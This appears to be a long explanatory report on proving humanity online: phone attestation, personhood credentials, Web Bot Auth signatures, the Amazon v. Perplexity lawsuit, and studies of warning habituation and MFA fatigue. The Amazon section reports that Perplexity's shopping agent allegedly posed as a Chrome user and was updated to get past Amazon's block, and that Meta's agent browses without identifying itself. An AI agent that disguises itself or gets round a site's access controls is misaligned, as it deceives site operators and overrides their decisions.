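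More broadly, Doctorow fears that sites will use attestation to turn away anyone who blocks adverts or trackers. The EFF article adds that some people with photosensitive epilepsy or low vision rely on browser add-ons that reformat pages, so a site that refused modified browsers would lock them out too. This objection applies more to the 2023 plan than to the phone check, because Google's stated requirements for the check concern the phone and don't mention add-ons in the browser that displays the code.

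The objection about independent versions of Android is harder to answer. Someone who installs GrapheneOS has shown a strong interest in security, which is hardly evidence of being a bot. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Attestation News*, the GrapheneOS project says the purpose of such systems is to stop people from using hardware and software that Apple or Google hasn't approved. Outsiders can't easily verify the companies' motives, but the effect on competition would be the same either way. In *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, Holwerda (2026) wants governments to treat services such as payments and official ID as vital infrastructure and require them to work with alternative software.

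For now, people who can't complete the phone check can take a visual or audio challenge instead, according to Google's help page as of July 2026. The page describes the phone check as experimental, although Android Authority reported in May that the QR code would replace the picture puzzles.

Those alternatives limit what the check can achieve. Davidson and colleagues discuss an issuer that accepts a CAPTCHA as well as device attestation, to be fair to people without a suitable device. A token from that issuer is only as good as the easier check. The same applies to Google's QR code, because an agent that can't scan it can ask for the puzzle instead, and the best agents now solve most common puzzles. If Google withdraws the puzzles, it will shut out everyone without an approved phone. It could instead apply a stricter score to visitors who choose the puzzles, but those visitors would include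 people without approved phones.

Attestation establishes that there is a real phone, but whether it makes fraud uneconomic depends mostly on how many accounts one phone can approve. Zhen doesn't specify this limit. Suppose a phone costs $60. If it can approve 20 new accounts a day for a year, it adds less than one cent to the cost of each account. If it can only ever approve five, it adds $12.

### A wave at the camera

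Google is also testing a check that asks visitors to make hand gestures in front of a camera. Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification* explains that the system extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand from one or more videos. Google says it records no sound, never associates the videos with a person's identity, and deletes them after the check. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, finds it unclear whether Google keeps any other data, because the Google Cloud page also says the company stores the information it collects in line with its general privacy policy.

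Unlike the phone check, the gesture check goes back to testing what people can do. Visitors need a camera and a hand they can move as instructed, which rules out some people with paralysis, a limb difference or a severe tremor. Google offers them the visual and audio challenges instead, so a blind person who also can't make the gestures has only the audio challenge left.

The gestures are meant to show that someone is there at that moment, which a token can't do. But McNeal relays a report that testers have already got past the check. Google is still developing it, so a later version may do better, but a video of a hand is just more data from the visitor's computer, and the website's operator has to decide whether to trust it.

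### One credential for each person

A phone can prove that it is a genuine device without anyone checking its owner. A personhood credential is a digital token that shows an issuer has checked that the holder is a real, distinct person, without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Personhood credentials*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations.

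Personhood credentials rely on the fact that AI systems can't yet pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. The issuer therefore verifies each person with a check that involves the physical world, perhaps by looking at a passport or scanning part of the body, and gives them at most one credential. The holder then uses it online without revealing their name.

Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person, and that pseudonym stays the same on every visit. A forum can see that two accounts use the same credential and refuse the second, but it can't find out what the holder does on a dating site, even if the two sites and the issuer compare records. This would stop a banned spammer from returning by hand with a new account, because the forum would see the same pseudonym. It would also make a mistaken ban much more serious, since the person couldn't open a new account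 either.

World ID is the largest attempt to build something like this. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched it in 2023 under the name Worldcoin. People visit a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their eyes and turns the pattern of each iris into a numerical code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person gets a World ID on their phone. They can then use it to show a website that they are enrolled without revealing which enrolled person they are.

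World had verified about 17 million people by late 2025, or about 0.2% of the world's population. A general website therefore couldn't require a World ID without turning away nearly everyone.

Authorities in several countries have also restricted the project. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same two months later, after finding that collecting face and iris images was unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people for scans, on the grounds that the money could undermine free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and that November Thailand's regulator ordered it to delete data from about 1.2 million people.

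World replies that the Orb deletes its images by default, and that several separate organisations hold encrypted pieces of each iris code, so none of them has the whole code. This reduces the damage from a leak but doesn't address the Brazilian concern, which was about why people agreed to the scan.

### Can an issuer really enforce "one per person"?

To stop people from enrolling twice, an issuer that uses biometrics has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. The more people are enrolled, the greater the chance of a false match, which makes the system reject a new person as a duplicate.

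If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, and *N* people have enrolled, the newcomer's chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

assuming that the comparisons are independent. Take an invented rate of one false match in 10 billion comparisons. With 17 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly refuse about one newcomer in 600. With a billion enrolled, it would wrongly refuse nearly one in ten. The issuer could demand a closer match before refusing anyone, but it would then miss more people who were enrolling a second time. This is the trade-off of the puzzle's pass mark again, and it is the reason World gives for using irises, which differ more from person to person than faces do.

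Issuers that rely on documents have different problems. A person may have two passports, a corrupt official can register people who don't exist, and a government that issues credentials can refuse them to its critics. Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part online. But if a website accepts credentials from five issuers, some people will be able to get five. A limit of a few credentials per person is still far better than letting one person hold thousands.

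People also lose credentials. If an issuer never replaces them, someone who loses the phone holding theirs can no longer prove they are a person. But an issuer that offers replacements must reliably cancel the old credential, or people can falsely claim a loss and keep both.

### Who is using the credential now?

Even a perfect issuer can only confirm that a real person enrolled, not that this person is at the keyboard or intended the action about to be taken. The owner may have lent or sold the credential, a thief may have taken it, or the owner's AI agent may be using it.

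In May 2023, before World ID had formally launched, TechCrunch reported on a black market in which people's verified credentials cost as little as $30. That is cheap for a fraudster who needs one convincing account, but 10,000 accounts would cost $300,000, assuming that 10,000 people are willing to sell and the price doesn't rise. A credential that people can sell is therefore still of some use against large-scale fraud.

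Issuers can make a credential harder to transfer by locking it to one phone. The European Union's project for proving age online does this, according to a report that Tsai quotes, with keys stored in protected hardware so that nobody can copy a credential to another device. But the owner can still hand over the phone, and critics say the requirement makes the system depend on a few approved devices and operating systems.

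An issuer could also compare the user's face with the enrolled person's each time the credential is used. World offers a check that compares a selfie with an enrolment image stored on the phone. This gives much better evidence that the right person is present, and it should deter buyers, who would need the seller's face for every use. However, it adds friction, brings back the errors of face recognition, and shows only that the owner was there for the selfie, so an agent could still carry out the next 50 actions.

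Some transfers are also reasonable. A woman who handles her father's online appointments may need to use his credential, and a rule that catches every borrowed credential will catch her too. Her father may be one of the people the site was trying not to exclude when it dropped its puzzles.

Adler and colleagues accept some uses of a credential by an agent. They suggest that people could use credentials to show that an agent is acting for a real person. A website could then hold that person responsible, under a pseudonym, for what the agent does. This is sensible, but the credential then no longer separates people from agents. It shows that a person is somewhere behind the visit and limits how many different visitors that person can appear to be.

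### Limiting numbers instead

If a credential can't show who is present, a site could instead limit how much each visitor can do. Mozilla argues that the harm from bots comes from their ability to operate "beyond human scale", so a site needs only a dependable limit on each visitor. The limit has to be tied to something an attacker can't easily get in large numbers, such as a phone, a phone number, a paid subscription or a long-standing account.

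Mozilla's proposal is called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT. TechSpot reports that Cloudflare is developing it with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. It would work roughly as follows, with the browser doing everything in the background:

1. A service that already knows the user, such as a VPN company they pay, gives their browser some "endorsements".
2. When the user visits a new site, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential. The site learns that the endorsement came from one of the services it trusts but not which one.
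3. The browser shows the credential on later visits. The site can raise or lower a hidden allowance according to how the visitor behaves.

The site learns only whether the visitor is still within the limit. An agent can carry its user's credential, but it then gets no more access than the user would. TechSpot describes a token as proof that a human is involved, or that an agent is acting for one. Mozilla's design supports a slightly weaker claim, because a paid subscription shows little more than that someone paid for it.

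Because the site can't tell which service endorsed a visitor, it has to give everyone the same starting allowance, and Mozilla says this must suit the weakest service the site accepts. A site that wants to admit more people will accept more kinds of endorsement, including some that are easier for attackers to obtain, so it must lower the starting allowance for everyone. Visitors can earn a larger allowance over time, which helps regular visitors but not someone who needs one form from a council website.

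People with no endorsements would still get a CAPTCHA or have to create an account. They are likely to include people who are new to the internet and people with few accounts. PACT is also not yet a working service, as *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported at the end of July, and Mozilla says the whole system still needs thorough privacy and security analysis.

### Who can't get one

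Many people don't have a phone that could vouch for them. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated in 2023 that 54% of the world's population owned a smartphone. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults that year, 90% had one, compared with 76% of those aged 65 and over. Older people also tend to be slower at puzzles, so a site that offers a puzzle to anyone without a smartphone gives the harder check to many of those least able to pass it.

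Having a phone isn't always enough. The phone may belong to an employer who blocks new apps, or the whole family may share it. A blind owner has to find a QR code on a screen and hold the camera steady in front of it, although Google lists a "Click to Verify" button for people already browsing on an iPhone or iPad.

Credentials based on documents exclude a different group. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, roughly half of them children. Most live in poorer countries in Africa and South Asia. Other people have papers that don't match their current name or appearance, or left their papers behind when they fled.

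Biometric checks don't require papers, but some people can't give a usable scan. Years of manual work can wear down fingerprints, eye disease or injury can make an iris unreadable, and some people are born without irises. Others may object to face or eye scans for religious reasons, or because they have good cause to fear that a government will obtain the records.

The best evidence on making such a check compulsory comes from a large randomised trial in Jharkhand, India, where some food ration shops began to require biometric proof of identity (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*). The requirement didn't measurably reduce the amount of food that went missing, but it cut benefits by about 10% for people who hadn't previously linked an ID to their ration account.

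These households needed food, and many sites that use CAPTCHAs protect something far less important. But the trial measured both kinds of error, and Google has not yet done so publicly for its phone check or its hand-gesture check. An issuer can reduce the harm by letting a clerk approve people whose scan fails, or by letting enrolled people vouch for a neighbour. Both methods rely on somebody's judgement and make it a little easier to enrol a person who doesn't exist.

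## Can agents be made to identify themselves?

Puzzles, behavioural scores and phone checks are mostly meant to keep agents out. But many site owners would accept an assistant working for a real customer, and object only to agents they know nothing about. They could check who sent an agent and what it is allowed to do, instead of whether the visitor is human.

An office receptionist does something similar with couriers. If a courier shows a delivery firm's badge, the receptionist lets them into the post room but not the rest of the building. The receptionist doesn't need to know much about the courier, as long as the badge is genuine and the firm takes responsibility for them.

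### How an agent signs its requests

Programs have long been able to give a name when they ask for a web page. But the name is just a line of text, and a program can put anything there, including the name of an ordinary browser. Web Bot Auth, a set of proposed technical standards, replaces the name with a digital signature. Suppose a company runs a travel assistant. Following the outline in the glossary entry *Web Bot Auth*, its visit to a hotel's website would go like this:

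1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the matching public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. Whenever the assistant asks for a page, it signs parts of the request with the private key. It also says where to find the public key.
3. The hotel's site, or a network such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
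4. The site applies the hotel's policy for that company. It might let the assistant search and book, but not post reviews.

A program without the private key can't produce a valid signature, so it can't impersonate this company's assistant. Signatures also expire quickly, which limits the use of a copied one. Cloudflare recommends a lifetime of about a minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, an online guide to the proposal.

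The signature identifies the company but not the customer. It doesn't show that the customer wanted this particular room, or what kind of visitor made the request. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a paper on verifying agents, points out that one operator can enrol a person, a simple script and a fully autonomous agent, and all three will receive identical access tokens. An operator can likewise sign requests from all three with the same key.

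Even so, knowing the company is useful. If its assistant makes 500 bookings and cancels them all, the hotel can complain to the company or ban its agents. The company therefore has a reason to stop its customers from misusing the assistant. But a ban also affects customers who did nothing wrong, much as a limit on a shared internet address affects everyone who uses it.

Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a "card" stating who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect. A site can count the requests, but it has to trust what the operator says about the agent's purpose.

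### How far Web Bot Auth has got

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is still drafting the standard for Web Bot Auth. In August 2026 the group replaced an earlier draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), with its own text. The September version, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), was still a draft. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group had planned to send its main specifications for approval by the end of April, so it is running late.

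Some companies have gone ahead anyway. Cloudflare checks these signatures for the sites it serves and keeps a public directory of the bots and agents it recognises. Since August 2025 it has listed "signed agents", which act on a user's instructions, separately from bots such as search crawlers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was one of the first. A listing helps site owners see who runs an agent, and they can still refuse an agent access.

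It is hard to say how much agent traffic carries a signature, or how many site owners have set a policy for signed agents. Cloudflare serves a large share of the web, so many sites could use its checks, but that doesn't show how many do. Adoption is far from complete, since Amazon says two prominent assistants, from Perplexity and Meta, don't identify themselves at all.

### Why would an agent sign?

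Signing identifies only the agents whose operators choose to cooperate. A spammer has no reason to, and neither does a legitimate company that expects sites to turn its agents away. In the Davis study, Manus, the only agent that identifies itself, was also the only one that failed its tasks under Cloudflare's free controls. An operator who saw that result might well conclude that it is better not to identify its agents.

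Supporters of signing can reply that it also helps sites deal with agents that don't sign. Once most legitimate agents carry signatures, an unsigned visitor that looks automated is more likely to be malicious, and the site can treat it more strictly. Stricter treatment would also give operators a reason to sign.

A site that blocks unsigned visitors that look automated risks blocking people. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits, 10,000 of them from agents. Its detector blocks 95% of agent visits and 1% of human visits, which is 9,500 agent visits and 900 human ones. If 8,000 of the agent visits carry signatures the site accepts, and the site runs its detector only on the remaining visits, it blocks 1,900 agent visits and the same 900 human ones.

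The site now admits 7,600 welcome agent visits that it would otherwise have blocked, and it blocks no more people than before. But people now account for about a third of the blocked visits, up from 9%, because most agents no longer go through the detector.

If the owner then sets a stricter threshold that blocks 99% of the unsigned agent visits but also 5% of the human ones, the site stops 80 more agent visits and 3,600 more human visits. This could be worth it if those 80 visits were all serious attacks on bank accounts, but it clearly wouldn't be for a shop worried about someone copying its prices.

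The people most at risk of being mistaken for bots are those whose browsing already looks unusual, such as users of an assistive switch or a privacy tool. They can't fix the problem by signing their requests, because Web Bot Auth identifies the operators of automated programs. They would need something like a personhood credential, and many people can't get one. A site that wants to be strict with unsigned automation therefore has to measure how often its detector mistakes people for bots, both before and after agents start signing.

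### Tests that only agents can pass

Some websites need to keep out people rather than agents. *aCAPTCHA* reports that platforms meant only for agents already exist, and that none of them checks whether its users are agents. A person could join one, pose as an agent and post whatever they liked.

The paper proposes a reverse CAPTCHA, a task that is easy for an AI model but too hard for a person within a strict time limit. For example, a site might show several pages of text and require an answer to a question about them within a few seconds. The overlap problem is much less of a worry here because people can't read fast enough to pass, however hard they try.

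An ordinary website can't reliably keep agents out by refusing everyone who passes an agent-only test, because an agent trying to get in could give a wrong answer on purpose or let the time run out. Although passing the test is good evidence that an agent is involved, the website can't treat failure as evidence that the visitor is human.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that an agent will do what follows, because a person could have an agent take the test and then do the posting themselves. *aCAPTCHA* presents its test as a way to admit agents, not as a replacement for ordinary CAPTCHAs. On a site that wants to keep agents out, the test would catch only those willing to reveal themselves, and the site would learn more about them from a signature.

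### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon doesn't want the assistant in its store. According to Press Gazette, Amazon alleges that Perplexity deliberately disguises the assistant as a customer using Google's Chrome browser, and says it told Perplexity's executives at least five times that their agents may not enter the store covertly.

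According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that let Comet back in. Amazon sued that November.

The early rulings were about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A district court in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Perplexity appealed, and much of the argument was about who was visiting Amazon when the assistant shopped there.

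EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, argued that the user was the one accessing Amazon. It described Comet as having three parts: a browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside the browser, and Perplexity's servers, which determine what the assistant should do. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with Amazon, and the user's password never goes to Perplexity's servers. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, argued on the other side that customers can't "pass along" their access to password-protected pages to a company that the site has expressly told to stay out.

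On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win this part of its case, because the customer was the one accessing its computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals.

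Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling is narrow. It concerns the CFAA and a similar California law, on the facts of this case. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

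Amazon has since moved in that direction. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is back in the district court, and different facts could still change the result.

The previous evening, Amazon had started to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compares assistants to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from Muse, but Meta refused.

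The appeals court has ruled that, under one kind of law, the customer is the one who sent the agent. That doesn't oblige a shop to serve the agent. Amazon evidently has some way of recognising Muse, since it blocked Muse even though the agent didn't declare itself.

Amazon is right that a shop should be able to tell who is visiting. But its position also shows why operators may prefer not to identify their agents, since signing gains the customer nothing if the shop refuses every outside agent that identifies itself. Security isn't Amazon's only motive, either. It has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Constantin reports that Amazon also objects to agents bypassing the personalised parts of its pages.

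In his comments on the ruling, which appear below McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman doesn't think there is an easy answer. If websites can enforce any ban through their terms, people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking that they have permission. But websites need some power to refuse visitors, because some are hostile.

### When an agent is how someone uses the web

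A blanket ban on agents can also lock out disabled people. Someone with a severe tremor may find it exhausting to order groceries by pressing 40 small buttons, but could tell an agent to repeat last week's order. A blind person could ask an agent to fill in a form whose boxes have no labels. In both cases the agent works as assistive technology, like a screen reader, although it does more of the task.

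A site that blocks such an agent will probably record a success, because the control was meant to stop agents. The person using the agent can't buy their groceries, but the site doesn't count them as a false rejection.

Lawyers have raised a version of this concern in the Amazon case. ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* warns that Amazon's reading of the law could affect screen readers and tools that change text spacing or block pop-ups for people with visual or cognitive disabilities. Most of these tools are much simpler than AI agents, and the appeals court has since rejected Amazon's reading. But the comparison is reasonable because, like agents, they come between the user and the page in ways a site's owner might not like.

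Some blind people already use language models to solve CAPTCHAs, and many screen reader users told WebAIM that they use AI for guidance with online tasks. But "guidance" could mean asking a chatbot where to find the search button, which a ban on agents wouldn't prevent. To measure the harm a ban does, we'd need to know how many people can complete a task only with an agent.

Agents are also an imperfect substitute for an accessible website. An agent that misreads a page may order the wrong medicine, and a blind customer may have no easy way to notice. Site owners might use agents as an excuse to leave their forms unlabelled.

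A site can't sensibly admit only agents that work for disabled people. It would have to ask customers to prove a disability, which is intrusive, and anyone copying its prices could claim to have one. Admitting any agent that has a known operator and keeps within the site's limits would be fairer. Customers wouldn't have to disclose a disability, because an agent's signature identifies only its operator.

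Agents can identify themselves most easily when a large company runs them on its own servers. If the agent runs on the customer's computer, as Comet's assistant does, the company can't safely put its private key in every copy. Someone running a free agent at home could publish their own key, but a site that accepts only well-known operators would still block the agent.

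## How do people respond when security gets in their way?

Puzzles, phone checks and prompts depend on people's cooperation. Someone who passes a check may have paid it no attention, found a way round it, or done what the page asked because it looked official. Most of the research concerns passwords and browser warnings and predates today's AI agents, but the people studied faced much the same demands.

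### Why people work around controls

Adams and Sasse's 1999 paper "Users Are Not the Enemy" put much of the blame for weak passwords on the password rules, whereas security staff used to blame careless employees. According to Herley's summary in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), people struggled to think of passwords that were both secure and memorable, understood the threats poorly and had little motivation, so they got round the rules. Adams and Sasse added that many policies set users and security staff against each other.

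Security demands can be unrealistic even for someone who wants to comply. Herley cites an estimate that a typical person had 25 accounts with passwords but only six or seven different passwords. Anyone who obeyed the usual rule against reusing passwords would have had to remember about four times as many.

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burdens of complying against the benefits to them. They put up with a certain amount of effort before their compliance declined. Beautement and colleagues call this limited willingness a compliance budget. Some rules had clearly exceeded it, since employees routinely ignored orders to encrypt laptops and portable drives.

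If people have such a budget, the effect of a new control depends on what else they've had to do. An accountant might not mind one extra login check, but after three passwords and a picture puzzle, the same check could lead them to start leaving the computer unlocked over lunch. A designer who tests the check by itself won't see this effect.

Seventeen interviews can show people's reasons but not how common those reasons are or how large the budget is. A later study, *Comply or die is dead*, analysed interviews with 126 employees and also found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work. Both studies rely on people's own explanations, and it is easier to tell a researcher that you were too busy than to admit that you couldn't be bothered.

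### When ignoring advice makes sense

Herley argued that ignoring security advice is often rational. Suppose an attack affects 1% of people each year, and each victim spends ten hours sorting out the damage. That averages six minutes per person per year. Even advice that prevented every attack would take more time than it saved if following it took each person more than about one second a day.

The same argument holds when users' time is priced in money. Herley valued the time of the roughly 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage. At that rate, it would cost $15.9 billion a year for each of them to spend a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). Herley put the country's direct losses from phishing at about $60 million a year, so the precaution would cost roughly 265 times as much as the crime. Banks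 also refunded most victims, which left customers with even less to gain.

Later evidence weakens one of Herley's examples. A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm that a website is what it claims to be, or that the connection is private. The cause may be someone intercepting the connection or a mistake by the site's owner. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. However, *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes warnings that alerted people in Syria to an apparent attack on connections to Facebook, and people in China to attacks on Google and GitHub. False alarms are still thought to be far more common than attacks.

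The $60 million in Herley's calculation is also what criminals took while many people were already being careful, and they might have taken much more if everyone had stopped. Herley mainly counts the harm to the person who ignores the advice, but a hospital employee who gives away a password can expose thousands of patients.

Still, Herley's method is useful for judging a control whose burden falls on other people. A 20-second picture puzzle shown to a million visitors takes up about 5,600 hours of their time. The site loses none of those hours and gets most of the benefit, so it isn't surprising that some visitors give up on CAPTCHAs.

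### Do people ignore warnings?

Many security experts thought browser warnings were useless because people would click through anything. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this by counting how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The browsers collected the data automatically from users who had agreed to share it.

The table shows how often people heeded each type of warning by not continuing to the page. A malware warning says that a site may install harmful software.

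| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 93% | 77% |
| Phishing | 91% | 82% |
| Certificate | 67% | 30% |

People heeded most of the warnings in five of the six cases. Laboratory studies had suggested that people would ignore far more of them. In one study of 100 people, 55% to 100% clicked through certificate warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When other researchers repeated that study, over 40% of their participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

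People can heed or ignore a warning without much thought. Nearly half of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and nearly half of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of these warnings. Firefox's option to permanently remember a decision to ignore a certificate warning was ticked by default, but about a fifth of the people who reached it unticked it, which suggests some care.

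Technical skill doesn't seem to make people more likely to heed security warnings. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for those on Windows, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may be more willing to take risks, although they didn't measure skill directly. People who are good at CAPTCHAs may therefore be no more likely than others to obey a prompt to stop.

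The largest gap in the table, for certificate warnings, arises partly because Firefox by default saved a decision to ignore a warning, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. If someone turned back from one faulty site but visited a second one nine times, Firefox would show two warnings and record that the person heeded 50% of them, while Chrome would show ten and record 10%. The Firefox figure also comes from only about 11,000 warnings, shown to people using test versions of the browser.

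The warning's design also accounts for some of the gap. When Google briefly showed a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, people heeded 44% of warnings, up from 30%, according to Felt and colleagues.

### Obeying without understanding

Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. They replaced the technical language with a short, plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal the visitor's information. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". They tested several versions in 2014 to separate the effect of the wording from that of the layout, each on more than 4,000 warnings in pre-release copies of Chrome.

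| Version | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|
| Old words, old layout | 31% |
| New words, old layout | 32% |
| New words, new layout | 58% |
| New words, new layout, yellow background | 53% |

The new wording alone made almost no difference, but the layout nearly doubled the share of warnings that people heeded. Google released the version without the yellow background, and the share rose from 37% to 62% among ordinary users. It was still 61% several months later, so the improvement wasn't just a reaction to something new.

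People understood the new warning little better than the old one. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 answers to short survey questions about the wording of several browsers' warnings. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. With the new wording, 49% correctly chose the hacker, up from 38%, but 50% would be right by guessing. For a bank's website, only 18% correctly identified bank statements as the information at risk, the same as with the old wording. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computers.

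Felt and colleagues mainly wanted people to understand warnings, and secondarily to obey them. They acknowledged achieving only the second goal. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed over 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings. They too note that better designs have led people to heed more warnings, but that earlier research suggests many people still don't understand them.

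People may not need to understand a warning about a dangerous site to obey it, because leaving is nearly always safe. Obeying without understanding is less satisfactory when a click is supposed to show what someone wants. If moving a button can change the answers of a quarter of users, those answers depend as much on the button's position as on what the users intend. Criminals can also use the same design methods to get people to press the wrong button.

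### What repetition does to attention

People can stop noticing even a well-designed warning because of habituation, the decline in attention that comes from seeing the same thing repeatedly. Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply by the second viewing and continued to fall after that, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

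In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 young adults over five days. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images, 160 of them warnings, while a camera tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others varied, sometimes having a red background or an added symbol, and sometimes jiggling or zooming.

People looked at fewer points in each warning as the week went on. Their attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

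No ordinary computer user sees 160 warnings a day, so Vance and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment. Students used an app store on their own phones for three weeks, choosing and installing three apps every weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. All of the students had passed a quiz on these rules. The researchers secretly ran the store, and the apps were actually safe.

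The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five of these lists a day. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

The students knew the rules, so ignorance can't explain the decline. Inattention may not explain all of it. They had to install three apps a day to complete the task, and nothing bad happened when they accepted a forbidden one, so some may have read the warning and stopped believing it. The 21-point difference between the groups still suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem, because a new background colour wouldn't obviously restore their belief.

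Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By the end, students who saw changing warnings still accepted about a quarter of the forbidden apps. Movement and colour don't help people who use screen readers, and movement can be unpleasant for people who are sensitive to it. If a genuine warning can look like almost anything, people will also find it harder to recognise a fake.

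Habituation matters most when the contents of a message change but its appearance doesn't. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people repeatedly dismissed the same message in quick succession. Only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. In the same way, a person who approves an AI agent's actions all day could easily miss the one that matters.

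### Login requests that wear people down

Criminals can also trigger repeated security prompts themselves. Many organisations require employees to approve a login in a phone app after entering their password. Someone who has stolen the password can keep trying to log in, and each attempt sends the employee another request. The attacker hopes the employee will eventually approve one by mistake or to make the phone stop buzzing. In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems after a contractor received repeated requests and eventually accepted one.

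Suppose someone has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of approving any one unexpected request. If the requests are independent, the chance that they approve at least one of 50 is about 64%. The real chance could be higher, because people get tired, or lower, because 50 requests in a row might prompt them to call the security team.

The employee's experience makes this worse, because nearly every earlier request came from their own login and was right to approve. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, a person who always taps "Approve" is right 99.9% of the time but approves every request the control is meant to stop.

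With number matching, the login screen displays a short number that the employee must type into the app on their phone. A careless tap no longer approves a login, and someone who isn't logging in has no number to type. Microsoft made number matching standard for approval requests in its Authenticator app in 2023.

An attacker can still phone the employee, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number. A fake login page can also show it to someone who believes they are logging in normally. But both require more work than sending requests until somebody gives in.

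Number matching requires people to copy a number between two screens at every genuine login. This takes most people a few seconds, but it is harder for someone with low vision or poor short-term memory. Limiting how many requests an account can send in an hour would also make it harder to wear people down, and few honest users would notice the limit.

### Fake CAPTCHAs

People who have learned to click past warnings have also learned to do what a CAPTCHA tells them. They are used to websites that give them an odd task, without explanation, before letting them in. Criminals exploit this habit with fake CAPTCHA pages, whose instructions lead visitors to run commands that may install password-stealing software on their own computers. Security companies often call this technique ClickFix.

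A fake CAPTCHA gets visitors to carry out the criminal's instructions themselves, so the criminal doesn't have to find a flaw in the browser. The same desire to reach a page that makes people ignore browser warnings can make them obey a fake CAPTCHA, because obeying looks like the quickest way to get there. Someone who wants to be careful about security may follow the instructions because they appear to be a security check.

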